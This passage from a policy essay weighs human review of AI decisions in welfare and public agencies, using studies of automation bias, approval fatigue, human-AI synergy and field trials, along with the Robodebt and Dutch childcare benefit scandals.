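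To counter selective adherence, the office needs to limit the official's discretion and check how she uses it. It can hide names and nationalities where they don't affect the claim, write down which reasons justify an override, and compare overrides across groups. The EU Policy Lab recommends guidance on when to override, continuous monitoring of results, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. These steps do little about an official who approves every machine recommendation, because she has no overrides and so a comparison shows no difference between groups.

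An office therefore has to find out which problem it has, or whether it has both, before it chooses a remedy. Laux and Ruschemeier note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the EU's AI Act names, although overseers are probably subject to others.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

Reviewers can also trust a system too much and too little at the same time. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, observed this in 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps. Government officials decide the claims. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The researchers based the questions on mistakes agencies had made, and two specialists confirmed the correct answer to each.

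A control group of 31 caseworkers had no help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, varying the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100% across caseworkers. The control group answered 49% of the questions correctly, and the caseworkers with a chatbot averaged 70%. Those whose chatbots were at least 96% accurate reached 76%.

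The averages do not show what happened when the chatbot was wrong. Gosciak and colleagues compared answers to 35 questions that had sometimes appeared with a wrong suggestion.

| Questions | Correct answers without help | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |
| 4 easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| 11 medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| 20 hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

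A wrong suggestion from the chatbot halved the overall share of correct answers. The harm was greatest on the easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer without help. There, a correct suggestion raised the share of correct answers by about 10 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by about 45, so a chatbot would have to be right about 81% of the time to do more good than harm. On the hard questions it would have to be right only about 17% of the time, because caseworkers answered few of them correctly without help. Four easy questions are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap between easy and hard questions is large enough to matter when an office decides where to offer advice.

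The company Nava has built a real chatbot for these caseworkers. It answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76% of a smaller set when it had to write its own answers. It would presumably do better on easy questions, though an office should check this.

Caseworkers also turned down good advice. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65% of the hard questions right. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau", because making an already accurate chatbot more accurate adds less and less to the accuracy of the people using it. (Pooled results from other experiments also suggest that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone.)

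The caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of its accuracy were almost uncorrelated with its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and how often they agreed with it didn't differ significantly with its quality. Advice to trust the chatbot more would have helped caseworkers with a good one but harmed those with a bad one.

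If benefits officials rejected correct proposals as often as these caseworkers missed the right answer despite a correct suggestion, they would reject more than 260,000 of them a year. Real officials should do far better, because they specialise in fewer benefits and the researchers deliberately picked difficult questions. The caseworkers also had no search engine or policy manual, and 37% of them failed an attention check, although the results were similar among those who passed. Still, the 1% in the opening calculation is only an assumption, and a benefits office would have to measure its own rate.

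Gosciak and colleagues are testing whether it helps to quote the exact policy text beside each suggestion, so that caseworkers can check the suggestion. They are more doubtful about general warnings, which may reduce trust in correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. Checking would also take time, and the chatbot had saved almost none. The median time per question was 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without.

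### Whether the skill to review lasts

Each of these experiments tested people over a short period, but an official may review claims for ten years. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that overseeing an automated system makes people worse at overseeing it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) restates her argument that the more a system can do, the less its operators practise the work and the less they know about the situation when they have to step in. The system also leaves them the rare and difficult cases, which demand the most skill.

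Bainbridge, writing about industrial plants and aircraft, added that the first people to supervise an automated system use skills they learned by doing the work manually. Their successors have no chance to learn those skills the same way. In the benefits office, an official who decided 10,000 claims by hand before the system arrived knows what late holiday pay looks like, but a colleague who joined afterwards may have seen it only as a line in the system's summary.

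The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 but still carried out some examinations without it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues that compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience.

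A fall of six percentage points in three months is alarming if AI caused it, but Zhou warns that the study was observational and that the two groups of patients differed in sex and use of sedation. The researchers adjusted for several such differences, but others may remain. They also didn't report how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which affects how much the doctors find. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation. It found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

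By contrast, a longer study from Japan found no decline in adenoma detection in examinations done without AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years after it put AI in half of its examination rooms. It analysed 4,712 patients, divided equally between examinations with and without AI. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas beforehand improved, and the weaker ones stayed about the same.

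These doctors moved between rooms with and without AI throughout the study, so they never stopped practising unaided. That might have protected their skill, although the Polish doctors also kept doing some unaided examinations. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers concede that studies of lost skill differ too much in length, patients and methods to support firm conclusions.

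Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, raised a different worry about the same data. Doctors had found more invasive cancers in the rooms without AI, and Henry and East suggested that the system might distract doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese researchers replied that the numbers were small (31 cancers without AI and 16 with it) and that tumours of this size are hard to miss with or without help. If Henry and East are right, a benefits office has to worry about its officials' attention as well as their skill. A screen that highlights one deposit may distract an official from the surgeon's letter.

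Spotting a growth on a moving image is also quite different from applying an income rule, and the two skills may fade at different speeds. Nicolas Spatola's research on how people come to rely on AI help is closer to office work. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that, over time, people relied more on a system that gave them direct answers than on one that helped them deliberate. When the system later gave wrong guidance, the people given direct answers were worse at noticing even obvious errors. This opinion article gives no figures, but the finding suggests that a reviewer who does well in her first week may do much worse after a year.

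### Approval fatigue

AI agents add a more immediate strain, because many of them pause for approval as they work. Suppose the official must approve 30 steps on each claim and handles 20 claims a day. She would have to give 600 approvals, or one every 42 seconds for seven hours. Mitchell and colleagues call the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

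They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" by weakening the abilities that overseeing agents requires. The official has to keep track of the agent's plan, tools, reasoning and earlier actions, but this information arrives faster than she can read it, so she takes shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for instance, have treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The official also gets less practice at the work itself.

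Poor review could also make the agent worse, because developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. If a tired official approves whatever reads smoothly, training may reward smooth summaries over accurate ones, which would make the next version harder to check. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk but have no measurements showing that it has happened.

Their remedies fall partly to developers and partly to the organisations that use the agents. Some aim to keep the overseer thinking:

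- She records her own decision before she sees the agent's.
- The agent asks at important moments what evidence would change her mind.
- It does routine steps without asking, then presents related actions together for review.
- It stops for explicit approval before any action with serious consequences.

If the benefits agent stopped for approval only before ending a payment, the reviewer would handle at most 20 approvals a day instead of 600. Other remedies protect her over months and years. She takes enforced breaks, rotates between tasks, and regularly does the underlying work without AI. The office plants known errors, and if she misses them, it gives her a rest, a different task or more training. It also drops targets that reward speed, and doesn't assign oversight to anyone who benefits when the agent gets its approval.

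The World Economic Forum's article makes a similar proposal, comparing unaided practice to the flying that pilots must do without autopilot. Officials would also get some of this practice if they decided a random 5% of refusals before seeing the system's answer, as a test for automation bias.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking how long an official reads each file is workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data in the official's appraisal.

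Mitchell and colleagues disagree with the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that users judge a search engine's results but authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They agree that good tools are necessary, but do not think better explanations and logs will solve the problem, because a tired person may not read an explanation and a fluent one can increase misplaced trust.

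The case is plausible, but it draws on older research on automation, studies of programmers, essay writers and chatbot users, and people's own accounts of losing focus. It includes no measurements of officials before and after a year of supervising agents. The evidence for approval fatigue seems strong enough for an office to cut needless prompts now, which has little downside. A lasting loss of skill among overseers is less certain, but it would matter more for laws that depend on human approval.

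### An experiment with real officials

A benefits agency could settle much of this by randomly assigning 120 officials to three groups of 40 in a trial lasting at least a year. The first group would decide claims without AI. The second would review the system's proposals in the ordinary way. The third would review them with the proposed protections, including recording their own decisions before seeing the system's, regular practice without AI, and feedback on the planted errors they missed. The agency would also record what the system would have decided alone.

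The agency would give all three groups some invented claims with known answers, and the system's proposal would be wrong in some of them. Otherwise identical claims would carry names associated with different ethnic groups, to show whether officials treated those groups differently. The agency would test everyone at the start, after six months and after a year. Each time, officials who normally used AI would take the test both with and without it. The test without AI would show whether the second group had lost skill compared with the first.

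To detect a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 40%, each group would need to see roughly 400 planted errors in each round, or ten per official, and more if officials differed a lot. Spoiled decisions are rarer, so measuring them takes a larger sample. Telling a rate of 1% from one of 0.5% would take about 4,700 correct proposals per group. But 40 officials who each reviewed 20 files a day would get through that many in about six working days, and independent experts would have to reopen only the files that the officials had reversed.

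Before the trial began, ministers would need to say how many wrongful awards they would accept to prevent one wrongful refusal. If ordinary reviewers still did better on that measure after a year than the system working alone, the case for prior approval would be strong. If only the protected group did better, a law that required human approval without the protections would achieve very little. If neither group did, the agency would help more claimants by moving its reviewers to audits and appeals.

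## Whether people and AI decide better together

An official who works with an AI system can do better than she would alone and still do worse than the system would alone. Suppose a benefits office gives her 100 old claims with known answers. She decides 88 correctly without help, the system decides 97 correctly, and she decides 94 correctly when she can see its proposals. Augmentation, her gain over working alone, is six claims. Synergy, the gain over whichever of the two does better alone, is minus three. If the system had decided only 80 correctly and she had decided 92 correctly with its help, augmentation and synergy would both be four, because she would do better alone than the system.

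Getting six more decisions right is a good reason to give officials the system. It doesn't justify keeping them in the process, because the system alone would have got three more right than the official did with its help. Many experiments never test the AI alone, so although they can show whether the system helps officials, they can't show whether keeping officials involved leads to better decisions.

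### The average over 420 papers

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined the results of 420 peer-reviewed papers on people working with generative AI. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and they repeat this work as new papers appear. In the run of 26 October 2026, people with AI outperformed people alone, with an average effect size of 0.53 across 1,955 effect sizes. Only 171 effect sizes came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone. In those experiments, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by an effect size of 0.35.

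An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, which lets researchers pool experiments that used different scales. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.53 moves an average person to about the 70th percentile of people working without AI. A loss of 0.35 puts the average combination of people and AI at about the 36th percentile of whichever did better alone. Neither figure can be converted into a number of claims, because some experiments measured speed or creativity rather than accuracy.

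The same researchers found a similar pattern in 2024, when they pooled 370 effect sizes, mostly from older kinds of AI. Combining people and AI brought a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a loss of 0.23 against whichever of the two did better alone. Hardly any experiments appear in both analyses, so the pattern seems to hold for newer AI too. The larger loss in 2026 doesn't show that teamwork has got worse, because the true loss could plausibly be anywhere between 0.18 and 0.52, and the estimate drops to 0.20 without eight unusual experiments.

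The results also varied widely between experiments. Roughly 93% of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance, so an office can't assume that its own officials will match the average. Gains over people alone were larger in small experiments, which can be a sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. Many of the published experiments also probably tested weaker models than an office could buy today. The automated method held up fairly well when a second AI from another company rechecked 30 papers at each stage. The second AI agreed with 90% of the decisions at the first screening and 83% at the full reading, and it found no wrong figures in the extracted results.

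### Deciding and creating

Supporters of co-creation need to know whether people do better writing with an AI than choosing between options with its advice. In the 2026 analysis, AI alone beat people by a wide margin on decision tasks, while the two performed about equally on creation tasks such as writing. People gained most from AI where it was better at the task than they were, so the gains over people alone were concentrated in decisions. This is at least as good a reason to let the AI decide as to give officials an AI adviser for each claim, because people who are worse than the AI at a task can improve a lot just by copying its answers.

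Their 2024 study found that people and AI together did worse on decision tasks than the better of the two alone, and that results were significantly better on creation tasks. A plausible explanation is that an official who edits an AI's draft of the income rule can keep the good sentences and replace the bad ones, but when the system proposes a refusal, she has to accept or reject the whole thing.

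How people and AI share the work may matter more. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the two. In the warehouse worker's claim, the system might add up her income while an official judges whether her back injury prevents her from working. Most oversight laws are instead written for an official who reviews the system's complete proposal. Dividing the work this way would not have helped this claimant, though, because the system alone would have calculated her income and would still have misread her holiday pay.

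Vaccaro and colleagues describe all these findings about tasks and methods as exploratory. They tested each feature separately and didn't correct for the number of tests. The features also overlap, so experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways that helped. A combination of people and AI can also do better than other combinations but worse than the AI alone. The findings suggest a way to organise co-creation, which an office would have to test. They don't affect the argument from political equality, which doesn't depend on better results.

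### Opportunity and risk

Two decision-makers together can do better than the better of them alone only if they make different mistakes and someone can tell which of them to believe. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) examined both conditions in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They put 3,957 questions to 416 people recruited online. The questions were of the kind that come up in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is dangerous or whether a model is lying. At least three people answered each question without help, and the researchers took the most common response as the human answer. They compared these answers with those of Sonnet, an AI model made by Anthropic.

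They use "opportunity" for the share of questions that people get right and the AI gets wrong, and "risk" for the share that the AI gets right and people get wrong.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

People were right on 62.5% of the questions and the AI on 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right on 78.0%, which is 12.7 percentage points more than the AI alone. A second AI added less than a group of people did, because Sonnet and Google's Gemini tended to fail on the same questions. On a subset kept for testing, a perfect choice between the two models would have been right 74.9% of the time. A perfect choice between people and either model would have been right 78% to 79% of the time.

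The opportunity is larger here than it would be in most offices, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks that both people and AI find hard. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by an overlapping team, reports an opportunity of only 8.9%, with the AI 19 points more accurate than people. In the benefits office, the opportunity cannot exceed 3%, because the system is wrong in only 3% of cases.

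Shi and colleagues tried to achieve this gain by helping people before they answered. One method showed them the AI's three most likely answers, each with a short reason, in random order. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%, because people did better on questions that Sonnet got right but worse on those it got wrong. Their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, which cut the opportunity from 12.7% to about 7%. In one set of detailed examples, they recognised 81.2% of the dangerous plans, compared with 89.7% without help.

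Offering people alternatives to the AI's top answer did little good. In a set of questions about lying, when the top answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time, which is worse than picking at random.

The other method was meant to divide the work by splitting each question into parts. The AI filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person. But in a set of questions about different cultures, 86.5% of sessions had no part left to fill in, so people reviewed the AI's answers instead. Their accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The researchers caution that they compared groups of answers and did not prove that the help caused these differences.

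They also tried collecting both answers and using a rule to choose between them, such as taking the more confident one. Across the 260 arrangements they tested, even the best-performing rule for each did on average 0.3 points worse than the better source alone. Xu and colleagues had gained 0.4 points, from 68.9% to 69.3%.

These rules failed because confidence is a poor guide to who is right. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a correct answer than for an incorrect one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement among the human raters was even less informative, at 64%.

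Shi and colleagues suggest giving people evidence without the AI's verdict. In earlier research on fact-checking, this helped people better judge when to rely on the AI. In the benefits office, the screen could show the worker's bank deposit next to the income rule and leave out the proposed refusal. The official would then have to work out for herself whether holiday pay counts.

### Information that the system lacks

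Unlike online raters, who see only what the researchers show them, officials can phone a school, remember a family or know which colleague writes well. Field trials in government show whether officials with such knowledge improve on the decisions AI would make alone.

A child protection team in Colorado has a few minutes to decide whether to investigate a report about a family, and it investigates about 30% of reports. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a randomised trial involving 4,681 children in one large county. For randomly chosen families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would take the child into foster care within two years. Children in these families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the other children in the trial (p = 0.07). They also scored 0.05 standard deviations lower on an index of six kinds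 of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect (p = 0.046).

The teams chose better which families to investigate, without investigating more families overall or more of those with high scores. The score summarised a family's history and left out the new allegation, which the team had just heard. Notes from the meetings suggest that teams with the score paid more attention to who had custody and what had changed recently, perhaps because they spent less effort piecing together the history. Most of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

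The law ruled out testing the algorithm alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the teams with the score did slightly better, although the difference was within the margin of error. The algorithm alone would also have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families. Teams without the score investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and access to the score seemed to reduce this disparity. The sample included only 170 Black children, so that result is tentative.

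The trial is good evidence against automating with this particular score, but weaker evidence against automation in general. The algorithm did not have the allegation, and a current language model could read a transcript of it. Grimon and Mills think reserving some information for the workers may have helped, partly by reminding them that their judgement mattered. But withholding information from a system limits how good it can become, so reserving it for workers makes sense only for an agency that has already decided to keep its officials.

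*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) also found that a score helped, but the officials used it differently. The randomised evaluation covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors with access to a risk score arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial gaps had widened. Reports may be a less reliable measure than hospital visits, since in Colorado they didn't clearly fall even though injuries did. The evaluation supports giving supervisors a score, but it doesn't show what the score would achieve without them.

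Peru's environmental enforcement agency let an algorithm decide alone, but only which legal analyst handled each case. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) examined 1,405 cases against companies in 2023. Managers assigned cases to 39 legal analysts, and an algorithm assigned them to another 56. About 40% of the cases managers assigned finished on time, and the rate for the algorithm's cases was about five percentage points lower. Fines and appeals didn't differ noticeably between the two groups.

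Managers tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts. The algorithm evened out workloads but had no data on who wrote well or knew an industry, and the agency ran it before 34 of the analysts had been hired. The researchers separately tested suggested completion dates, which raised timely completion by about four points, mainly in cases that managers had assigned. The most promising arrangement was therefore for managers to choose the analyst and software to propose the schedule. However, the statistical evidence for both effects is weak. The trial may also overstate how well managers assign cases, because they had fewer analysts than usual to consider.

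The lesson from Peru for automation is that an agency should find out what its managers know that its data leaves out. It should then either record that knowledge or let managers decide only the part that depends on it.

### Officials who fear blame

Extra knowledge helps little if officials have a reason to act against the policy. In the Swiss canton of Fribourg, the employment service tried to direct help towards people at risk of long unemployment. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) analysed a 2013–2014 trial there with 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers. For a randomly chosen half of the job seekers, the caseworker saw an algorithm's prediction of how long the person would be out of work.

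The caseworkers did the opposite of what the service wanted. They became more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month for people with short predictions, and those people found work sooner. People with long predictions got no extra attention.

Arni and Körtner think caseworkers put more effort into people with short predicted spells of unemployment because they feared blame. If the algorithm predicts two months and the person is still unemployed after six, a supervisor may wonder what the caseworker did wrong. Six months looks normal if the prediction was a year. Extra effort therefore protects the caseworker most when the predicted spell is short and seems achievable. This fits the results, because the increase in meetings was largest where the caseworker also expected a short spell. The trial also gives a reason to doubt that caseworkers simply prefer easy cases, since without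 the algorithm's prediction they did not favour the people they themselves expected to find work quickly. A direct test of the blame explanation would be to hide the predictions from supervisors and see whether the pattern disappeared.

One argument for automating the booking of meetings is that concern for reputation would no longer affect it. But this algorithm's predictions explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, while the caseworkers' own guesses explained 3.3%. Automation would have followed the policy exactly but given help to people almost at random.

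The benefits office could create the same problem by putting a risk score on each file, because officials who override the system already risk blame. Checking a random sample of both awards and refusals would reduce the pressure to go along with the system.

### Predicting need or predicting benefit

The strongest field evidence for following an algorithm's recommendations comes from Sweden. The public employment service uses an algorithm to estimate whether a job seeker will find work within six months. It then recommends either searching independently or joining a programme, such as coaching or training. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) examines 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made with these recommendations in 2022.

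The booking system matched job seekers with caseworkers almost at random. Although this wasn't a trial, Rambjer could therefore compare caseworkers who followed the algorithm closely with those who often departed from it, and estimate what the algorithm would have achieved alone. Among the people whom caseworkers left to search independently, the share who found work was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been under the algorithm's choices, so the caseworkers were worse at reserving programmes for the people who needed them most. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm, and the clients of those who deviated more had lower employment overall.

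These caseworkers had already seen the recommendations, so by these measures a person and a machine together did worse than the machine alone. The service put the machine's accuracy at only 68%, compared with 57% for random classification.

Poor judgement is only part of the explanation. People whom caseworkers left to search independently, recording good job prospects as the reason, did find work more often than a random selection would have. Rambjer infers that caseworkers also had other aims. For instance, they gave more programme places to people born in Sweden, which offset the algorithm's tendency to recommend programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified. Employment among the Swedish-born fell as a result, and employment among immigrants didn't change.

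One possible defence of the caseworkers is that the algorithm predicts the wrong thing. Even a perfect prediction of who will stay unemployed can't show who would benefit from a training course. Suppose a course has one place left. Amir has a 20% chance of finding work without it and a 25% chance with it, while Lena's chances are 50% and 70%. An algorithm that ranks people by their risk of unemployment would put Amir first. A caseworker who wants the course to do the most good would choose Lena, because it raises her chances by 20 percentage points and Amir's by only five.

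In Sweden the defence fails, because on average the caseworkers' departures from the algorithm served neither aim. The defence is stronger in Colorado, where a high score meant that a child was likely to enter foster care. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already been the subject of an investigation in the previous year, and a new investigation might have added little. Grimon and Mills think the teams took this into account. This complication did not arise for New York's bail judges, because the law required them to consider only the risk that the model predicted.

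An agency that has chosen to help the people at highest risk could reasonably use the Swedish results to limit overrides or to automate the recommendation. If it wants to help the people who would gain most, it first needs a different system, trained on data about how similar people fare with and without the programme. Collecting that data usually means running an experiment. The agency could start with applicants it has no strong reason to rank high or low, give the available places to some of them at random, and compare how many find work with and without a place.

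## What speed is worth and what it costs

Even where officials improve an AI system's decisions, their reviews cost money and keep claimants waiting. Suppose a review at the benefits office takes ten minutes on average, which is longer than checking one marked deposit but shorter than reviewing a full file. Reviewing all 1,000,000 decisions would then take about 167,000 hours a year, or roughly 100 full-time officials. If each official costs the office £50,000 a year, that is about £5 million, or £5 a review. Reviewing only the 200,000 refusals would take about 20 officials and cost about £1 million.

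### When a review pays for itself

Review is worthwhile when the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of the reviewers plus the harm from the extra wait and from the errors reviewers add. The harm from a wrongful refusal is the hardest to put a figure on, so we call it H. We again assume that officials catch 30% of the system's errors and make 1% of its correct decisions wrong, and that a wrongful award costs the office £1,000 before anyone notices it.

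Officials who review the refusals correct 1,800 wrongful ones but turn 1,940 correct ones into wrongful awards. Leaving delay aside, the review is worthwhile if 1,800 × H is more than £1 million for staff plus £1.94 million for the new wrongful awards, so H must be above about £1,630. A claimant who falls behind with her rent after a wrongful refusal could easily lose more than that.

Officials who review the 800,000 awards stop 7,200 wrongful ones, which saves £7.2 million, but they also turn 7,760 correct awards into wrongful refusals. The reviews cost £4 million, so reviewing awards is worthwhile only if H is below about £410. No value of H meets both conditions, so with reviewers like these, checking every decision is never the best choice.

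Delay further weakens the case for reviewing awards. If review adds a week, 776,000 people who qualify get their money a week later. If that costs each of them only £10 in overdraft fees and late rent, the total is £7.8 million, more than the reviews save. Delaying a refusal by a week usually matters less, because most of the people affected don't qualify. The warehouse worker would much rather wait a week for an award than get a wrongful refusal today.

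If better reviewers caught 80% of the errors and still wrongly changed 1% of the correct decisions, reviewing refusals would be worth the cost once H exceeded about £610.

### Robodebt

The number of people a fault harms is roughly the number it affects each week multiplied by the weeks until someone stops it. Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister, criticize the Emirati plan for AI agents on similar grounds. They argue that a caseworker's mistake harms one person, while an agent's can harm thousands before anyone notices. Officials can also all follow the same bad instruction, but they work through files more slowly.

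Australia's Robodebt scheme increased the number of welfare recipients contacted each week about fiftyfold. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the welfare department had long compared the incomes people declared with their employers' tax records. Each year, officers took about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, read them, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for details. From September 2016, an online system did most of this work and sent 20,000 notices a week.

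A notice asked the recipient to explain the discrepancy online. If she didn't reply, or only confirmed her employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her earnings come to A$500 a fortnight, so she seems to have had wages while she was claiming. She could then receive a demand to repay benefits she was entitled to, plus a 10% penalty.

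The scheme had removed the officer who read the file and asked the employer. Recipients now had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would reply online. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have predicted that a large share of the debts would result from people not replying. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system.

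By then newspapers had reported many wrong debts, but ministers defended the scheme, and averaging continued until November 2019. The government's own lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight. Tribunal members later cancelled individual debts because averaging couldn't prove them. The department corrected those cases but otherwise ignored the decisions. It changed its approach only after two people took the department to the Federal Court.

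Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. A Senate committee's final report, *Accountability and justice*, estimates that about 433,000 people had illegitimate debts, so the scheme reached most of them after its errors were public. The commission linked the debts to the suicides of two young men and was confident there were others.

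The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people. It later agreed to pay a further A$475 million if the courts approved, which would bring repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. Ministers had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion. The Australian Greens' *Robodebt* cites the commission's estimate that the scheme instead cost the government A$565 million overall. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries, which added to the cost.

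### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials took part throughout. The tax authority's software scored childcare benefit applications by risk, and staff examined those with high scores. From 2012, the authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little towards the childcare themselves, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020), which covers the first parliamentary inquiry. It regarded dual nationality as suspicious and stopped allowances without giving reasons. Parents sometimes had to repay all the benefit they had ever received because of a tiny mistake, as Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports.

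So the human step existed but failed at several levels. The second inquiry's report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2024), blames all three branches of government. Parliament passed badly designed laws and didn't repair them, the agencies acted unlawfully, and the administrative courts knew how devastating the results were but didn't protect people. Budget cuts made matters worse. Agencies justified spending on fraud checks with the money they expected to recover, which gave them a reason to look for fraud where there was none.

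About 69,000 people applied for redress, and the government recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims. Some families also had their children taken into care. Dutch News puts the number of children at more than 1,600 in one article and 3,104 in another, *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024).

Correction has taken years, and the government finished its main assessments only in early 2026, more than five years after the first inquiry reported. Each victim receives at least €30,000, but about 7,400 parents still had unresolved objections that February, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), a government announcement. Thousands more were waiting for compensation for further losses, such as that of a home or a job.

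### Which faults belonged to the machine

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh attribute the Dutch scandal to a self-learning system that wrongly accused about 35,000 families, but the parliamentary inquiry attributes less of it to software. One way to separate the causes is to imagine a careful official who has the whole file but must follow the same rules.

| Fault | Where it lay | Would the careful official have prevented it? |
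|---|---|---|
| Australia averaged annual pay, although the law required actual fortnightly income | Policy | No. Staff in a manual version in 2015 relied on the same tax data |
| Australian recipients had to disprove their debts | Policy | No |
| The Australian platform deleted some declared income and counted some earnings twice | Software | Probably, by comparing the result with the file |
| Dutch parents repaid everything after a small mistake | Law, and how officials and courts applied it | No |
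| Dutch officials treated dual nationality as suspicious | Policy and data | Only by refusing to use it |
| Dutch agencies shared risk scores that had no proper basis | Data handling | Sometimes, by asking what the score was based on |

People made the most damaging rules in both countries. In the Netherlands, the rules determined how much a family lost, while the risk scores affected which families the authority investigated. In Australia, automation mainly determined how many people a bad rule reached. The commission called the removal of human intervention "a key factor in the harm it did", which is consistent with the table. Officers who kept reading files and phoning employers, as they had before 2015, would have found the true earnings, but they couldn't have handled 20,000 cases a week.

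Robodebt used fixed rules and had no learning system. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of the automation as "extremely rigid". A current language model could detect that someone had worked for only half the year, but this would help that person only if the department let the model act on it.

An automated system can also go wrong when the law is sound. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's report on a later Australian scheme, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, is subtitled "when the law is changed but the system isn't". The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) reports the Ombudsman's finding that 964 jobseekers unlawfully lost their payments between April 2022 and July 2024. An office therefore needs to rerun its test cases whenever Parliament amends a rule or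 the supplier updates the software.

### Who benefits from speed

A simple way to judge the value of speed is to ask who loses if a decision takes a week longer. When the office owes the warehouse worker money, she loses. Robodebt's speed helped the government's budget but harmed recipients. Some of the supposed debts were five years old, and a week's delay would have cost the government a little interest.

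Dutch victims have had good reason to want speed. Some 9,000 parents were waiting for a committee to assess their individual losses, which would have taken another 15 years. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) reports that the government asked them to choose between two faster routes that use standard amounts. A standard amount may be wrong for a particular family, but parents who lost their home years ago would have little use for an exact amount that arrived in 2041.

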